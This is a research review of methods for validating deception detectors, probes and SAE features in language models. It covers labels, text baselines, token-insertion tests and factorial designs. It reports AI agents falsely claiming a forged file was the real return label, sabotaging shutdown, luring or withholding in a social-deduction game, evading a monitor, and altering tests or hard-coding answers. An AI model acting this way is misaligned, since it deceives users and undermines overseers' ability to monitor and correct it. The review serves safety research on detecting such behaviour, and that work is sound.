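Confusion and instruction-following have both misled researchers before. Gupta and colleagues describe a study that reported models sabotaging a shutdown mechanism, apparently to preserve themselves. Later work traced much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions and an incentive to finish the task. Smith and colleagues found a similar problem in an early version of a test. In it, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says the right answer will help build a weapon, and demands a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A rule that counted every knowingly wrong answer as deception would include these replies, although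 the model was hiding nothing.

### Three levels of evidence

Gupta and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence, according to what a result allows researchers to claim.

- Behavioural evidence establishes how often a model does something in a given setting, as judged by a given evaluator. A sycophancy benchmark, for example, can show how often a model agrees with a user's false belief.
- Functional evidence establishes that the behaviour reliably has some effect, without attributing intent. Experiments that measure how far long conversations with a model shift people's opinions are of this kind.
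- Causal-mechanistic evidence establishes why the behaviour happens. In one study, researchers found a direction in the activations of several open models that seemed to control refusal. When they removed it, the models stopped refusing harmful requests, while their scores on general benchmarks hardly changed.

A study can provide evidence at the third level without the second, for instance by identifying the cause of a harmless behaviour. Gupta and colleagues also recommend that authors state which level they are aiming for, because readers tend to take words like "deception" as claims about causes even when the researchers only counted behaviours.

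The claim that a feature tracks withholding as a strategy requires evidence that the agent would have acted differently with other knowledge or other goals. Gupta and colleagues count it as causal evidence when behaviour predictably follows an objective as incentives change. The feature can track the strategy without causing anything. The further claim that the feature helps to produce the withholding requires an intervention on the feature. A name based on 25 texts that strongly activate the feature does not support either claim.

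### Where the label comes from

Once the claim is written, each test case needs a label that comes from something other than the feature. The usual sources of labels support different conclusions.

| Source of the label | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Role assigned in the prompt | What the prompt told the agent to do | Whether the agent is trying to mislead anyone or playing a part |
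| Private information logged by the environment | What information the agent had, and when | Why the agent kept it to itself |
| Execution records | What happened, and which results the agent had received | Whether a false report was deliberate |
| Goal or belief trained into the model | What the training data contained or rewarded | Whether the model has the goal or belief |
| Chain of thought | A plan that the model wrote down | Plans it did not write down |
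| Language-model judge | How a reader classifies the transcript | Anything the transcript doesn't reveal |

An assigned role is the easiest label to obtain and one of the weakest, since an agent told to play a liar may only be following instructions. *Four Bridges* assigns knowledge instead, and the game's server logs who received it, along with every vote. Three judge models label the content of each chat message, such as a proposal that someone take a certain room. They do not see who was informed, which room was deadly or how the game ended. Fixed rules combine these labels with the logged facts, so a proposal that someone take the deadly room counts as luring only if it comes from the informed player. The words alone therefore do not determine the label, which is close to what a test of the example claim needs.

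Execution records serve the same purpose for agents that do office tasks. *AgentDecept* describes an agent whose user wanted to forward an email containing a return label for a cabinet. The attachment was unreadable, so the agent wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename, sent it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The benchmark uses a language model as an auditor to compare such reports with the tool results and track when the agent could have known each fact. For example, if the agent runs code in turn 5, the result counts as known only from turn 6. Honestly reported failures do not count as deception.

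The auditor looks for what the paper calls "behavioral deception", a report that materially misleads the user. The paper excludes the agent's subjective intent from this label. To label a report as concealment or equivocation, the auditor needs evidence of prior knowledge. For falsification it needs only a false claim and a record that contradicts it, although its instructions also exclude innocent errors. Across nine models, falsification makes up about 83% of the cases with an agreed type. A feature that matched these labels well might therefore track false claims of success, whether the agent was hiding a failure or had assumed that its code would work.

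Training a goal or belief into a model should give researchers more control, but they then have to check that the training worked. A model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green, for example, is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. *Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving, surveys seven families of model organisms, which are models trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the misbehaviour. It reports only limited evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they are supposed to be lying about, because their creators had usually verified only the behaviour. Dishonest training may also fail to produce a general strategy. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* reports that training mid-sized models on their own plausible but false reasoning usually had almost the same effects on other tasks as training them on true reasoning.

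Chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, can provide the clearest label, because the model may state that it intends to mislead the user. But Smith and colleagues point out that this method labels any deceptive plan the model doesn't write down as honest. It also ensures that every positive example contains language about deceiving someone. The labelling method therefore creates a surface correlate, which is a serious flaw in a test of whether a feature follows strategy or wording. The problem is smaller if researchers compute the feature from the agent's messages alone, but attention still carries information from the reasoning into the activations on those messages. Casey and colleagues asked their agents for private thoughts but excluded them from the classification, partly because a model may write differently in a field it knows someone is recording.

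### How reliable the labels are

In *Four Bridges*, the classifications based on the three judges were unanimous in 346 of 392 baseline runs (88%). Three people also classified a sample of 24 runs. On average, they agreed with the automatic classifier on the exact category, such as luring or withholding, in 85% of runs, and on the broader family (honest, deceptive or mixed) in 91%. These figures are reasonable for a difficult task, but with a sample of 24, each run changes an annotator's score by about 4 percentage points.

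Label errors limit how well any feature can appear to perform. Suppose half the true cases are positive, a random share e of the labels in each class is wrong, and a feature separates the true classes perfectly. A case labelled positive outranks one labelled negative whenever both labels are right, and half the time when exactly one is wrong:

AUROC = (1 − e)² + ½ × 2e(1 − e) = 1 − e

With 15% of the labels wrong, a perfect feature would score 0.85. Errors that follow the wording are worse than random ones. If a judge marks evasive-sounding messages as withholding, a feature for evasive language will score too high and a feature for the strategy too low.

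Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) describe systematic labelling errors in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They asked open models questions neutrally, asked again under pressure, and looked for contradictions. When GPT-5 reviewed the candidates with the full background information, about 25% of the labels changed. In one category, which tested whether models judge a message differently when it is presented as their own, 46% of labels were unstable. Sycophancy labels were unreliable partly because a hint about the user's opinion can change an answer at random, in either direction, and the original rule counted every change towards the user's opinion as sycophancy.

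The choice of judge also affects the labels. Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers from fine-tuned models and found rates of misaligned answers from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on which model judged them and whether scores exactly on the threshold counted.

High agreement with people does not guarantee a valid label. DeceptionBench, a set of 150 scenarios for testing whether models deceive, has a reported human agreement of 97.1%. Gupta and colleagues audited it and found that in 27 scenarios (18%), at least one version of the prompt left out the fact the model was supposed to be hiding. In one, a wealthy client has a certificate for a $50,000 charitable donation and wants an associate to present it to the tax authority. The fact that the client never made the donation appears in the judge's notes but not in the prompt. A model that presents the certificate therefore has nothing to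 conceal, and a feature for concealment should be inactive. Two readers with the judge's notes could still agree that the model deceived the authority.

Facts of this kind can at least be checked. EleutherAI's *Aletheia Retrospective*, about a lie-detection contest, warns that judges will be less useful for lies that depend on how an agent weighs evidence, particularly when the judge is less capable than the model it assesses.

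### The case against current labels

To show that a deception detector works, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as strategic deception or as honest. Smith and colleagues argue that the main problem is that such a label implies something about the model's beliefs and goals, and that better judges would not solve this. People who study animals can usually assume a goal, such as getting food, and infer the animal's beliefs from its actions. With a language model, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain. In a plain conversation, the model also does nothing but talk, so there is no other behaviour that could contradict its words.

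They support this with cases in which the same text has several plausible explanations:

- Researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, with rewards that favoured certain nationalities and a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have been planning to evade the monitor, or it may only have acquired a habit.
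- In a scenario from MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, the model is a Secret Service agent guarding a facility under the White House, and the president asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely replied that everything was secure, but it also narrated its own posture and adrenaline, as in a novel. It may have been writing fiction.
- A prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. It kept to this identity under most questioning, whereas a request to stop role-playing almost always ended its MASK personas. Its claim to be Qwen was false, but it may not have been a lie.

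One researcher, replying to Smith and colleagues on the forum LessWrong, favours a workaround that Smith and colleagues also discuss, which is to look for any statement the model believes to be false, whether or not it is trying to deceive anyone. The researcher argues that experiments can establish what a model believes about many factual statements. The workaround suits strategies that consist of false statements, but it still depends on the model's belief staying the same between the neutral question and the test. Hopkins and colleagues doubt that it always does, and suggest that a model playing a company's spokesperson may hold different beliefs while in the role. The workaround helps less with withholding information, since a player who says "Sounds good, let's do that" has stated nothing false.

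Another reply on the same page questions the distinction between role-play and real deception. A human actor has a character of their own to return to, but a language model may have only a default role, and what matters for safety is whether it would drop the deceptive role when the stakes were real. This replaces a question about the model's state of mind with one about what it would do in other circumstances, which is the right kind of question to ask about a strategy. That question is hard to answer by experiment, because the model may treat a prompt describing high stakes as part of the fiction. When Casey and colleagues told the informed player that the deadly room was permanently fatal, the rate of deceptive behaviour fell from 100% to 76% in Claude Opus 5 and changed by less than ten percentage points in the other seven models.

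Changing what the other players knew had a much larger effect. When every player learned that one of them knew the deadly room, the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 90% to zero. This is evidence that its behaviour depended on what the others knew. However, the uninformed players also seemed to ask more often who was informed, and the model may have been responding to that question. Comparisons like this label a model's policy in a setting, so they can show that withholding was strategic in general but leave individual runs uncertain.

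Smith and colleagues think the difficulties can be overcome. They consider agents promising to study because an agent's actions can contradict its words. The agent with the forged return label is a good example, since writing a substitute file under the original name is hard to explain as a slip of phrasing. They also warn that realistic tasks allow more alternative explanations.

### One label for several strategies

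Even a reliable label can cover strategies that have little in common inside the model. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, using linear probes on Gemma 2 9B. They gave the model an instruction to be honest or deceptive, followed by the beginning of a factual statement, and trained each probe to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received. They wrote separate pairs of instructions for 16 types of deception, including bluffing, evasion, concealment and outright lying, and evaluated the probes on ten datasets of conversations.

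A probe with generic instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single probe, chosen on separate data, reached 0.721. Picking the best specialised probe for each dataset gave 0.797, but this overstates performance because it relies on choosing probes after seeing the results. A fairer test used newly generated examples of each type of deception. The matching probe ranked among the top three in 8 of 16 cases, compared with about three expected by chance. The types also overlapped. Probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery and white lies gave very similar scores, while concealment grouped with bluffing and outright lies.

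Natarajan and colleagues conclude that these probes detect the intent to deceive, because the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance and the choice of facts only 2.5%. But the instructions differ in wording and framing as well as in the type of deception, and the researchers supplied the statements, so the model never chose to deceive anyone. The result supports the claim that "deception" is too broad a label more strongly than the claim that any of the probes tracks a strategy. Nobody has shown that SAE features or agents follow the same pattern.

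The labels in *Four Bridges* make it possible to check whether a feature tracks deception in general or only one deceptive strategy. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 both behaved deceptively in every baseline run, but Opus's main strategy was to lure another player towards the deadly room (90% of its runs), while Grok's was to withhold what it knew (69%). A feature that was active only for luring could detect 90% of Opus's deceptive runs but at most 31% of Grok's. If it were tested only on Opus, it could easily be mistaken for a general deception feature.

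## Testing whether words alone account for the feature

Once episodes have labels, the easiest test of a feature is to compare its AUROC with that of a baseline classifier given only the words. Most published comparisons of this kind concern linear probes on single texts. A more direct test inserts the words that most activate a feature into unrelated text, and its main results are for per-token SAE features.

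### Predicting the label from text

The usual baseline is TF-IDF with logistic regression. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes how TF-IDF turns each text into a list with one number per word in the vocabulary. Each number is the word's frequency in the text, scaled down if most texts contain the word and up if few do. Logistic regression then learns one weight per word, so the baseline is the same kind of classifier as a linear probe, with word counts in place of activations. The list can also include n-grams, which are runs of adjacent words or characters. In that study, where the task was to predict whether prompts were unsafe, runs of three to five characters worked better than words. A baseline can also use a sentence embedding, in which a separate network turns the text into a vector that reflects meaning as well as vocabulary.

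Classifiers that use only word counts can come close to probes. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that a classifier using single words and word pairs identified harmful prompts with accuracies of 0.84 to 1.00, mostly above 0.95. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), which sorted descriptions into ten emotions, guessing scored 10%, TF-IDF 54.6% and the best probe 63.6%, so word counts achieved 83% of the probe's improvement over guessing. Word counts did less well on sentiment in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), with an AUROC of 0.83 compared with 0.97 for a method using activations, because they cannot capture sarcasm or negation such as "not bad".

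Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) made the most relevant comparison for agents in *HACKTRACE*. They had Qwen3-8B write programs over up to three turns, and labelled an episode as a shortcut if the final files contained hard-coded answers, altered tests or something similar. They compared shortcuts only with other attempts at the same problem, so that differences in problem difficulty couldn't help a classifier. TF-IDF reached an AUROC of 0.953. A classifier using 22 simple properties of the final files reached 0.985, and the best classifier using only activations from the agent's own writing reached 0.987. Classifiers using activations from a second pass of the model over the finished work reached 0.990 to 0.998.

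The near-tie between 0.985 and 0.987 does not show that the activation classifier relied on wording. The labels describe what is in the files, so a good reader of the files should be able to predict them. When a strategy and its textual traces always occur together, a feature for the strategy scores the same as a feature for the traces, so the dataset cannot be used to distinguish them. Combining the file properties with the activations from the agent's own writing raised the AUROC to 0.997, which suggests that the two sources contained partly different information.

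A weak baseline can make a probe look good, so *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts only a probe's margin over the strongest baseline. The strongest baseline can differ between settings. In the coding experiments, a classifier using 15 of the 22 file properties scored 0.988 when the agent could edit the tests and 0.500, no better than chance, when it could not. Baseline scores also depend on the amount of training data. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, TF-IDF scored 0.836 on toxic language with 500 labelled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000.

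*Represented but misread* (2026) has one of the more thorough sets of baselines. It uses character n-grams, word n-grams, 14 surface statistics such as length and punctuation, and the average of the token embeddings before the network processes them. It also keeps all texts from the same source in the same split, so that no classifier can succeed by recognising the source. Length is worth checking separately, because pooled features can depend on it. To remove this cue, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, trimmed their data until sycophantic and other conversations had the same average length.

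Agent episodes can be too long for many embedding models, which accept only short inputs. One of the coding baselines read at most 512 tokens. For long stories, *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) used two embeddings, one of the entire text so far and one averaged over its parts, and counted a probe as better only if it beat both.

Researchers also have to decide which text the baseline receives. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports that probes beat a TF-IDF classifier only modestly before a model reasoned, and substantially afterwards. But the classifier received only the prompt, while the later activations also reflected the reasoning. A classifier that was also given the reasoning might have done as well as the probes.

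In *Four Bridges*, a baseline that receives only the reply "Sounds good, let's do that" must give informed and uninformed players the same score. A feature that separates them therefore depends on something outside the reply. If the baseline receives the player's full context, however, it can separate them by finding the sentence that reveals the deadly room. Researchers need both versions to test whether the wording of either the reply or the instructions is enough to tell the players apart.

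### What a gap over the baseline means

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, used linear probes on the activations at the last token of the prompt to predict, before the model starts to answer, what a user's request will require. One probe predicts whether the request needs outside information, another whether it needs processing such as arithmetic, and a third whether it changes anything in the world, such as a booking. They also wrote queries whose wording points to the wrong label. One mentions a report titled "Current Stock" that lists 44 cables, then asks how many cables the report lists. The title suggests looking up a live inventory, but the query already contains the answer.

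Joint accuracy counts a query as correct only if all three predictions are right. For Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

| Method | Ordinary test queries (920) | Misleading queries (220) |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | 94.02% | 60.45% |
| Word counts | 83.26% | 38.64% |
| Word and character n-grams | 85.98% | 35.91% |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.13% | 37.27% |

The probes' lead over the best baseline grew from 8 points to 22, and results were similar for three other models. So the probes were using something that these text classifiers did not extract. But the misleading words also affected the probes, which lost 34 points. On queries with a misleading cue about processing, the probe for processing was right 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probe for changes in the world was right 97% of the time on queries that targeted it, so resistance to misleading words can differ greatly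 between concepts, even within one model.

The gap means that a simple classifier can extract the label more easily from the activations than from the text, not that the text lacked the information. Choo and colleagues kept a misleading query only after Claude Sonnet 5 had labelled it without seeing the intended answers and had checked that the labels were correct, so a capable reader could recover the labels from the words. This is true more generally, because the full text determines a given model's activations. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* gives the same caution about its own comparisons.

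Choo and colleagues also did not test whether the probed activations affect which tools a model selects, and their labels describe single requests rather than strategies. A similar result for a "withholding information" feature would rule out a simple word list as the explanation, but it would not rule out other explanations, such as role-play.

### Random labels

Researchers worried about probes succeeding for the wrong reason well before they studied agents. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) examined probes that identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's tag.

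A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, while a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two scores its selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. The two were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the network's accuracy was much weaker evidence about ELMo because the network could learn almost any assignment of tags to words.

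*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) later objected that the control task favours pure memorisation, because it gives a word such as "love" a single tag even though the word can be a noun or a verb in real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the probes used a random model. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe.

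More recent versions preserve a suspected cue and randomise everything else. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe could have scored well by detecting a state's position in the sequence and predicting the success rate at that position. The control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks the link with individual questions. The real probes' AUROC exceeded the control's by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another. *Refit the Probe* (2026) instead exchanges whole sequences of labels between texts. A researcher studying agents could shuffle labels between episodes of the same task at the same turn, which would preserve any advantage from detecting the task or the turn number.

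Choosing the best of thousands of SAE features can produce a high score by chance, even though no classifier is trained that could memorise the labels. With 50 positive and 50 negative episodes, the AUROC of an irrelevant feature varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.06. The best of 16,384 such features would score about 0.73 if they varied independently. With 500 episodes of each kind, it would score about 0.57. Repeating the whole selection with shuffled labels shows how high the best score can get by chance.

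Training a probe on shuffled labels cannot detect reliance on wording. In *From Encoding to Generation*, a probe trained on shuffled labels scored 10.6%, almost exactly chance, while a TF-IDF classifier trained on the real labels scored 54.6%. A probe that had learned only emotional vocabulary would have passed this test.

### Inserting the words that activate a feature

Ma and colleagues tested the features themselves by changing the text. They started with 1,000 texts containing written reasoning and 1,000 ordinary web texts, cut into 64-token pieces, and took each feature's maximum activation in each piece. They then ranked features by Cohen's d, which measures a difference between two averages relative to the spread within the groups:

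d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on other text) / pooled standard deviation

If both groups have normal distributions with the same spread, a d of 0.8 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71, and a d of 0.2 to about 0.56. A feature became a candidate if it ranked among the top 100 in its configuration (a combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset) and had a d of at least 0.3, an AUROC of at least 0.6 and a statistically significant difference between the groups after correction for the number of features.

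The candidate features depended heavily on the dataset used to select them. For each Gemma 3 model and layer, Ma and colleagues selected one list of 100 candidates using difficult mathematics problems and a second list of 100 using more general questions. The two lists shared only 11 to 32 features, although both were supposed to contain features for reasoning.

For each candidate feature, they found the words and short phrases with the highest average activation. They inserted a few of these into ordinary text in eight ways, such as putting three words at the start, scattering them, replacing existing words or adding two-word phrases. Three words make up about 5% of a 64-token text. They measured the rise in activation with Cohen's d again, comparing 500 texts with insertions to 500 without, and classified the feature by the largest of the eight effects.

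| Rise after insertion | Classification | Share of candidates across 14 main configurations |
|---|---|---|
| d of at least 0.8, p < 0.01 | Token-driven | 23–66% |
| d from 0.5 to 0.8, p < 0.01 | Partially token-driven | 6–16% |
| d from 0.2 to 0.5, p < 0.05 | Weakly token-driven | 14–25% |
| Smaller or not significant | Context-dependent | 10–55% |

The reported figure of 45% to 90% of candidates responding to words combines the first three rows, so it includes features that respond only weakly. The strictest category still contains at least 23% of the candidates in every main configuration. Even the small effects are unlikely to be due to chance, because with 500 texts in each group, a d of 0.2 is about three times its standard error.

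Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 2B were less sensitive. Between 43% and 56% of their candidates responded, but at most 8% were token-driven. The average effect was below 0.3 in all four configurations, compared with 0.52 to 1.47 in the main experiments.

In one configuration, Gemma 3 12B at layer 22 with the mathematics dataset, inserting a few words into ordinary text raised mean activation from 417 to 550, which closed 94% of the gap to the mean of 558 on real reasoning. The median rose from 26 to 69, which closed only 36% of the gap to the reasoning median of 144. Strong responses raised the mean, but a typical activation remained well below its level on reasoning text.

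### Searching for counterexamples

A feature that does not respond to inserted words could still depend on a style or sentence pattern. Ma and colleagues therefore took up to 20 context-dependent features from each configuration and used Gemini 3 Pro to look for what else activated them. For each feature, they gave Gemini the feature's strongest words and examples of reasoning that activated it, with a value for each token. Gemini then proposed a pattern that the feature might be detecting.

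Gemini then wrote two kinds of test text, five of each per round. The first kind contained the pattern but no reasoning, and a text counted as a false positive if the feature's activation exceeded half its maximum on the original reasoning examples. The second kind paraphrased real reasoning without using the pattern, and a text counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search stopped after ten rounds, or earlier if it had found three valid examples of each kind. Gemini then classified the feature using all the evidence.

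None of the 248 features examined in the main experiments qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and Gemini rejected 236 of them with high confidence. All 117 features examined in the additional models also failed. Steering with three of the main candidates did not improve the model's accuracy.

The examples show what many features were detecting. One was active on first-person reasoning about interface design, AI research and a subtraction problem about stickers, with phrases like "First, I should consider". It was also active on a text about stocking a break room, which used words such as "effectively", "comprehensively" and "thoroughly". When Gemini rewrote the subtraction problem as plain statements without the first-person planning, the activation nearly disappeared. "First-person narration of steps" would be a better name for this feature than "reasoning".

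### Why sparsity can favour a cue

Ma and colleagues' simplified model, in which the SAE's penalty preserves a cue but removes varied reasoning, gives a formula for how much of the reasoning survives. An activation vector on reasoning text has two parts:

h = a × v + b × g

Here v is a direction shared by all reasoning texts, such as one for the word "wait", and a is its strength. The random vector g represents everything that varies from one reasoning text to another. It spreads evenly over D other directions and has an expected squared length of 1, so each coordinate of bg has a typical size of b / √D.

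The model assumes that the SAE already has a feature for every one of these directions, all at right angles. It then chooses feature values z that balance accurate rebuilding against a penalty λ on the size of the values. Because the directions are at right angles, each value can be chosen separately to minimise

(x − z)² + λ|z|

where x is the true coordinate. For positive z, the slope of this expression is 2(z − x) + λ, which is zero when z = x − λ/2. If x is smaller than λ/2, the best value is zero. Negative coordinates behave in the same way, so the penalty moves every coordinate towards zero by λ/2 and removes any coordinate smaller than that.

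A cue of strength a keeps a − λ/2, provided a is larger than λ/2. The varied part has many small coordinates, and the amount that survives depends on u, the cut-off divided by the typical size of a coordinate:

u = λ√D / (2b)

Let φ be the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. Averaging the squared surviving values over a normal distribution and adding up the D coordinates gives the expected recovered energy, which is the sum of the squared feature values:

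recovered energy = 2b² × [(1 + u²)(1 − Φ(u)) − u φ(u)]

Since 1 − Φ(u) is never larger than φ(u)/u, this is at most

2b² × φ(u) / u

With b = 1 and λ = 0.5, the cut-off is 0.25 and the original energy of the varied part is 1.

| Dimensions D | Typical coordinate | u | Upper bound on recovered energy | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.25 | 1 | 48% | 15% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 2.5 | 1.4% | 0.24% |

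A cue with strength 1 starts with the same energy as the whole varied part. The cue keeps a value of 0.75, or 56% of its energy, regardless of D. The more ways there are to express the reasoning, the more the SAE favours the cue.

But the theorem does not require v to represent a word. It shows that sparsity favours whatever stays constant across examples, which may be a word, a style or a strategy, depending on the model. If a model represented backtracking with one direction that was the same in every instance, the SAE would preserve that direction just as well as it would a direction for a word.

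The result is also weaker for SAEs that limit the number of active features instead of penalising their size. Ma and colleagues prove that if K features can be active, the expected share of the varied part's energy that they recover is at most

K × (2 ln(2D) + 2) / D

For K = 1 and D = 100, the bound is about 13%. Turn-averaged SAEs have about 128 active features, and with K = 128 the bound stays above 100% until D reaches about 2,400, so it rules nothing out below that point. The bound also does not account for the other content of the turn, which the same 128 features have to represent.

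### How far the results reach

Inserting words can change a text's meaning as well as its wording. Adding "but" between two sentences can turn a list into an objection, and starting a text with "Let us consider" can make it read as the beginning of an argument. A feature that responded to the new meaning would still count as token-driven. This is less likely when the inserted words are scattered at random, since the result is often incoherent. Ma and colleagues did not insert random words for comparison, so they cannot separate the effect of particular words from that of disrupting the text.

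Taking the maximum over tokens makes the test especially sensitive, because if a feature is active on the inserted word "wait", that one token can determine the value for the whole text. This is the right way to test whether a word is enough to activate a feature, but it does not show whether the feature also responds to something else.

Suppose a feature has an activation of 0 on ordinary text, 1 on "wait" without backtracking, 4 on backtracking without "wait" and 5 when both are present. If the values vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, inserting "wait" into ordinary text raises the activation by more than 3 standard deviations (d > 3), and the feature is classified as token-driven. Yet a monitor with a threshold of 2.5 would detect backtracking almost perfectly, with or without the word. For monitoring, the size of the response to words alone therefore matters more than whether there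 is one. Ma and colleagues say that their definition of a genuine reasoning feature is deliberately strict and that their results do not rule out mixed features or reasoning spread over many features.

Some of the counterexamples are debatable too. One supposedly non-reasoning text explains that plates need separate wrapping to protect fragile china, then lists the steps in order, which a reader could reasonably call planning. The plain version of the sticker problem preserves the arithmetic but removes the deciding what to do next, so a feature for deliberation should become less active. Since no feature has passed the search, its results don't show how often it would reject a valid one. Running it on a feature whose meaning researchers had established independently would help to estimate that rate.

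The findings may reflect how the candidates were chosen as much as how SAEs work. Mathematical solutions and web pages differ in tone, layout and subject as well as in reasoning, so ranking features by their difference between the two favours features for any of these. A feature for reasoning that ranked below the top 100 would not have been tested. The results also cover only individual per-token features on 64-token texts. Wang and colleagues found a span-averaged feature that detected backtracking in passages rewritten without its cue words, which suggests that span-averaged features may behave differently.

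### Inserting words into longer spans

The insertion test needs some changes for a turn-averaged feature because a long turn dilutes the inserted words. In a turn average like that of Der and colleagues, three inserted words have a direct weight of 4.7% in a 64-token text but only 0.6% in a 500-token turn, so a feature may fail to respond in the longer turn for that reason alone.

The number of inserted words should therefore increase in proportion to length. The researcher can base the proportion on the labelled episodes. If certain cue words make up 3% of the tokens in reports that conceal a failure and 1% in honest reports, the researcher should raise their share in honest reports by two percentage points, or 10 tokens in a 500-token report. Replacing existing words keeps the length constant, which matters if the feature's value is a sum. The researcher should change only the agent's own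 prose, since altering a tool call or a result could change what happened in the episode.

A turn-averaged feature has no values for individual tokens, so its cue words have to be found another way. One option is to train a linear model on separate episodes to predict the feature's activation from word counts, and take the words with the largest positive weights. The model's accuracy also shows whether words predict the feature. A text-only baseline for the label doesn't test this, because it predicts the strategy instead.

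Random words provide the missing comparison. In a second copy of each text, the researcher makes replacements at the same positions with words that are about as common in general text and as long in tokens, but that don't predict the feature. Any disruption from the replacements should then be similar in both copies. The share of the feature's response that the cue words can produce by themselves is

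cue share = (mean with cue words − mean with random words) / (mean on strategic spans − mean on ordinary spans)

Suppose the feature averages 1.0 on honest reports and 4.0 on concealing ones. Putting random words in the honest reports raises the average to 1.3, and putting cue words in them instead raises it to 2.8. The cue share is then (2.8 − 1.3) / (4.0 − 1.0), or 50%. Without the random-word control, the estimate would have been (2.8 − 1.0) / (4.0 − 1.0), or 60%. A share near 100% would mean that the cue words are enough to explain the difference between the two kinds of report, while a share near zero would mean that these words, at this density, explain little of it.

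A low share is convincing only if the test can detect a feature that does follow words. The researcher can check this with another feature from the same SAE whose activation the word-count model predicts almost perfectly. If inserting that feature's cue words at the same density has no effect on it either, the density is too low to make the test informative.

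## Varying the strategy and the wording independently

Inserting cue words into ordinary text can show that a feature responds to the words alone, but not whether it also responds to the strategy when those words are absent. A two-by-two design tests both by comparing texts with and without the strategy, each written in the strategy's usual wording and in other wording. Researchers have applied this design mainly to linear probes on single prompts, and in one case to span-averaged SAE features on single passages.

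### Four cells and two effects

Ordinary data mostly fills two of the four cells. For example, reports that conceal a failure tend to contain certain stock phrases, and honest reports tend not to. Suppose three features all have an average activation of 5 on typical concealing reports and 0 on typical honest ones. Those two cells cannot tell them apart, but the other two can:

| | Honest, other wording | Honest, usual wording of concealment | Concealing, other wording | Concealing, usual wording |
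|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Feature B | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Feature C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Write a(S, W) for the average activation in a cell, where S is 1 if the strategy is present and W is 1 if the usual wording is present. The two main effects are

effect of strategy = ½ × [a(1,1) − a(0,1) + a(1,0) − a(0,0)]

effect of wording = ½ × [a(1,1) − a(1,0) + a(0,1) − a(0,0)]

Feature A has a strategy effect of 4 and a wording effect of 1, and feature B has the reverse. In both cases the two effects add up to 5, the difference that ordinary data shows. Feature C has 2.5 for each effect, which suggests that it half follows the strategy. In fact it misses every concealing report in unusual wording. The interaction brings this out:

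interaction = a(1,1) − a(1,0) − a(0,1) + a(0,0)

It is 0 for features A and B and 5 for feature C. Researchers should therefore publish all four averages, not just the two main effects. For a probe or a monitor, the share of texts it flags can replace the average activation.

### Benchmark questions and chats

The clearest example concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Whether a prompt is a test is a property of the situation, not a strategy, but it raises the same problem because tests usually have a recognizable format. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained linear probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of each prompt. In the usual set-up, the evaluation prompts are multiple-choice questions and mathematics problems from benchmarks such as MMLU, ARC and GSM8K. The deployment prompts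 come from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots.

Devbunova also filled the other two cells. She used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite ShareGPT prompts in benchmark format. For evaluation in a conversational format, she used opening lines from MuTual, a dataset for testing reasoning about dialogue. She then compared a probe trained on the usual two cells with one trained on all four. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation.

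| Prompts | Source | Trained on two cells | Trained on four cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark format | MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Deployment, chat format | ShareGPT | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deployment, benchmark format | ShareGPT, rewritten | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Evaluation, chat format | MuTual | 0.0% | 100.0% |

Format has an effect of about 97 percentage points on the first probe, and context about 2. On the second probe, format has an effect of about 3 points and context about 96. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the chat prompts in an academic tone without changing their structure, the first probe classified almost none of them as evaluation, so it was responding to layout, such as lettered options, rather than formality.

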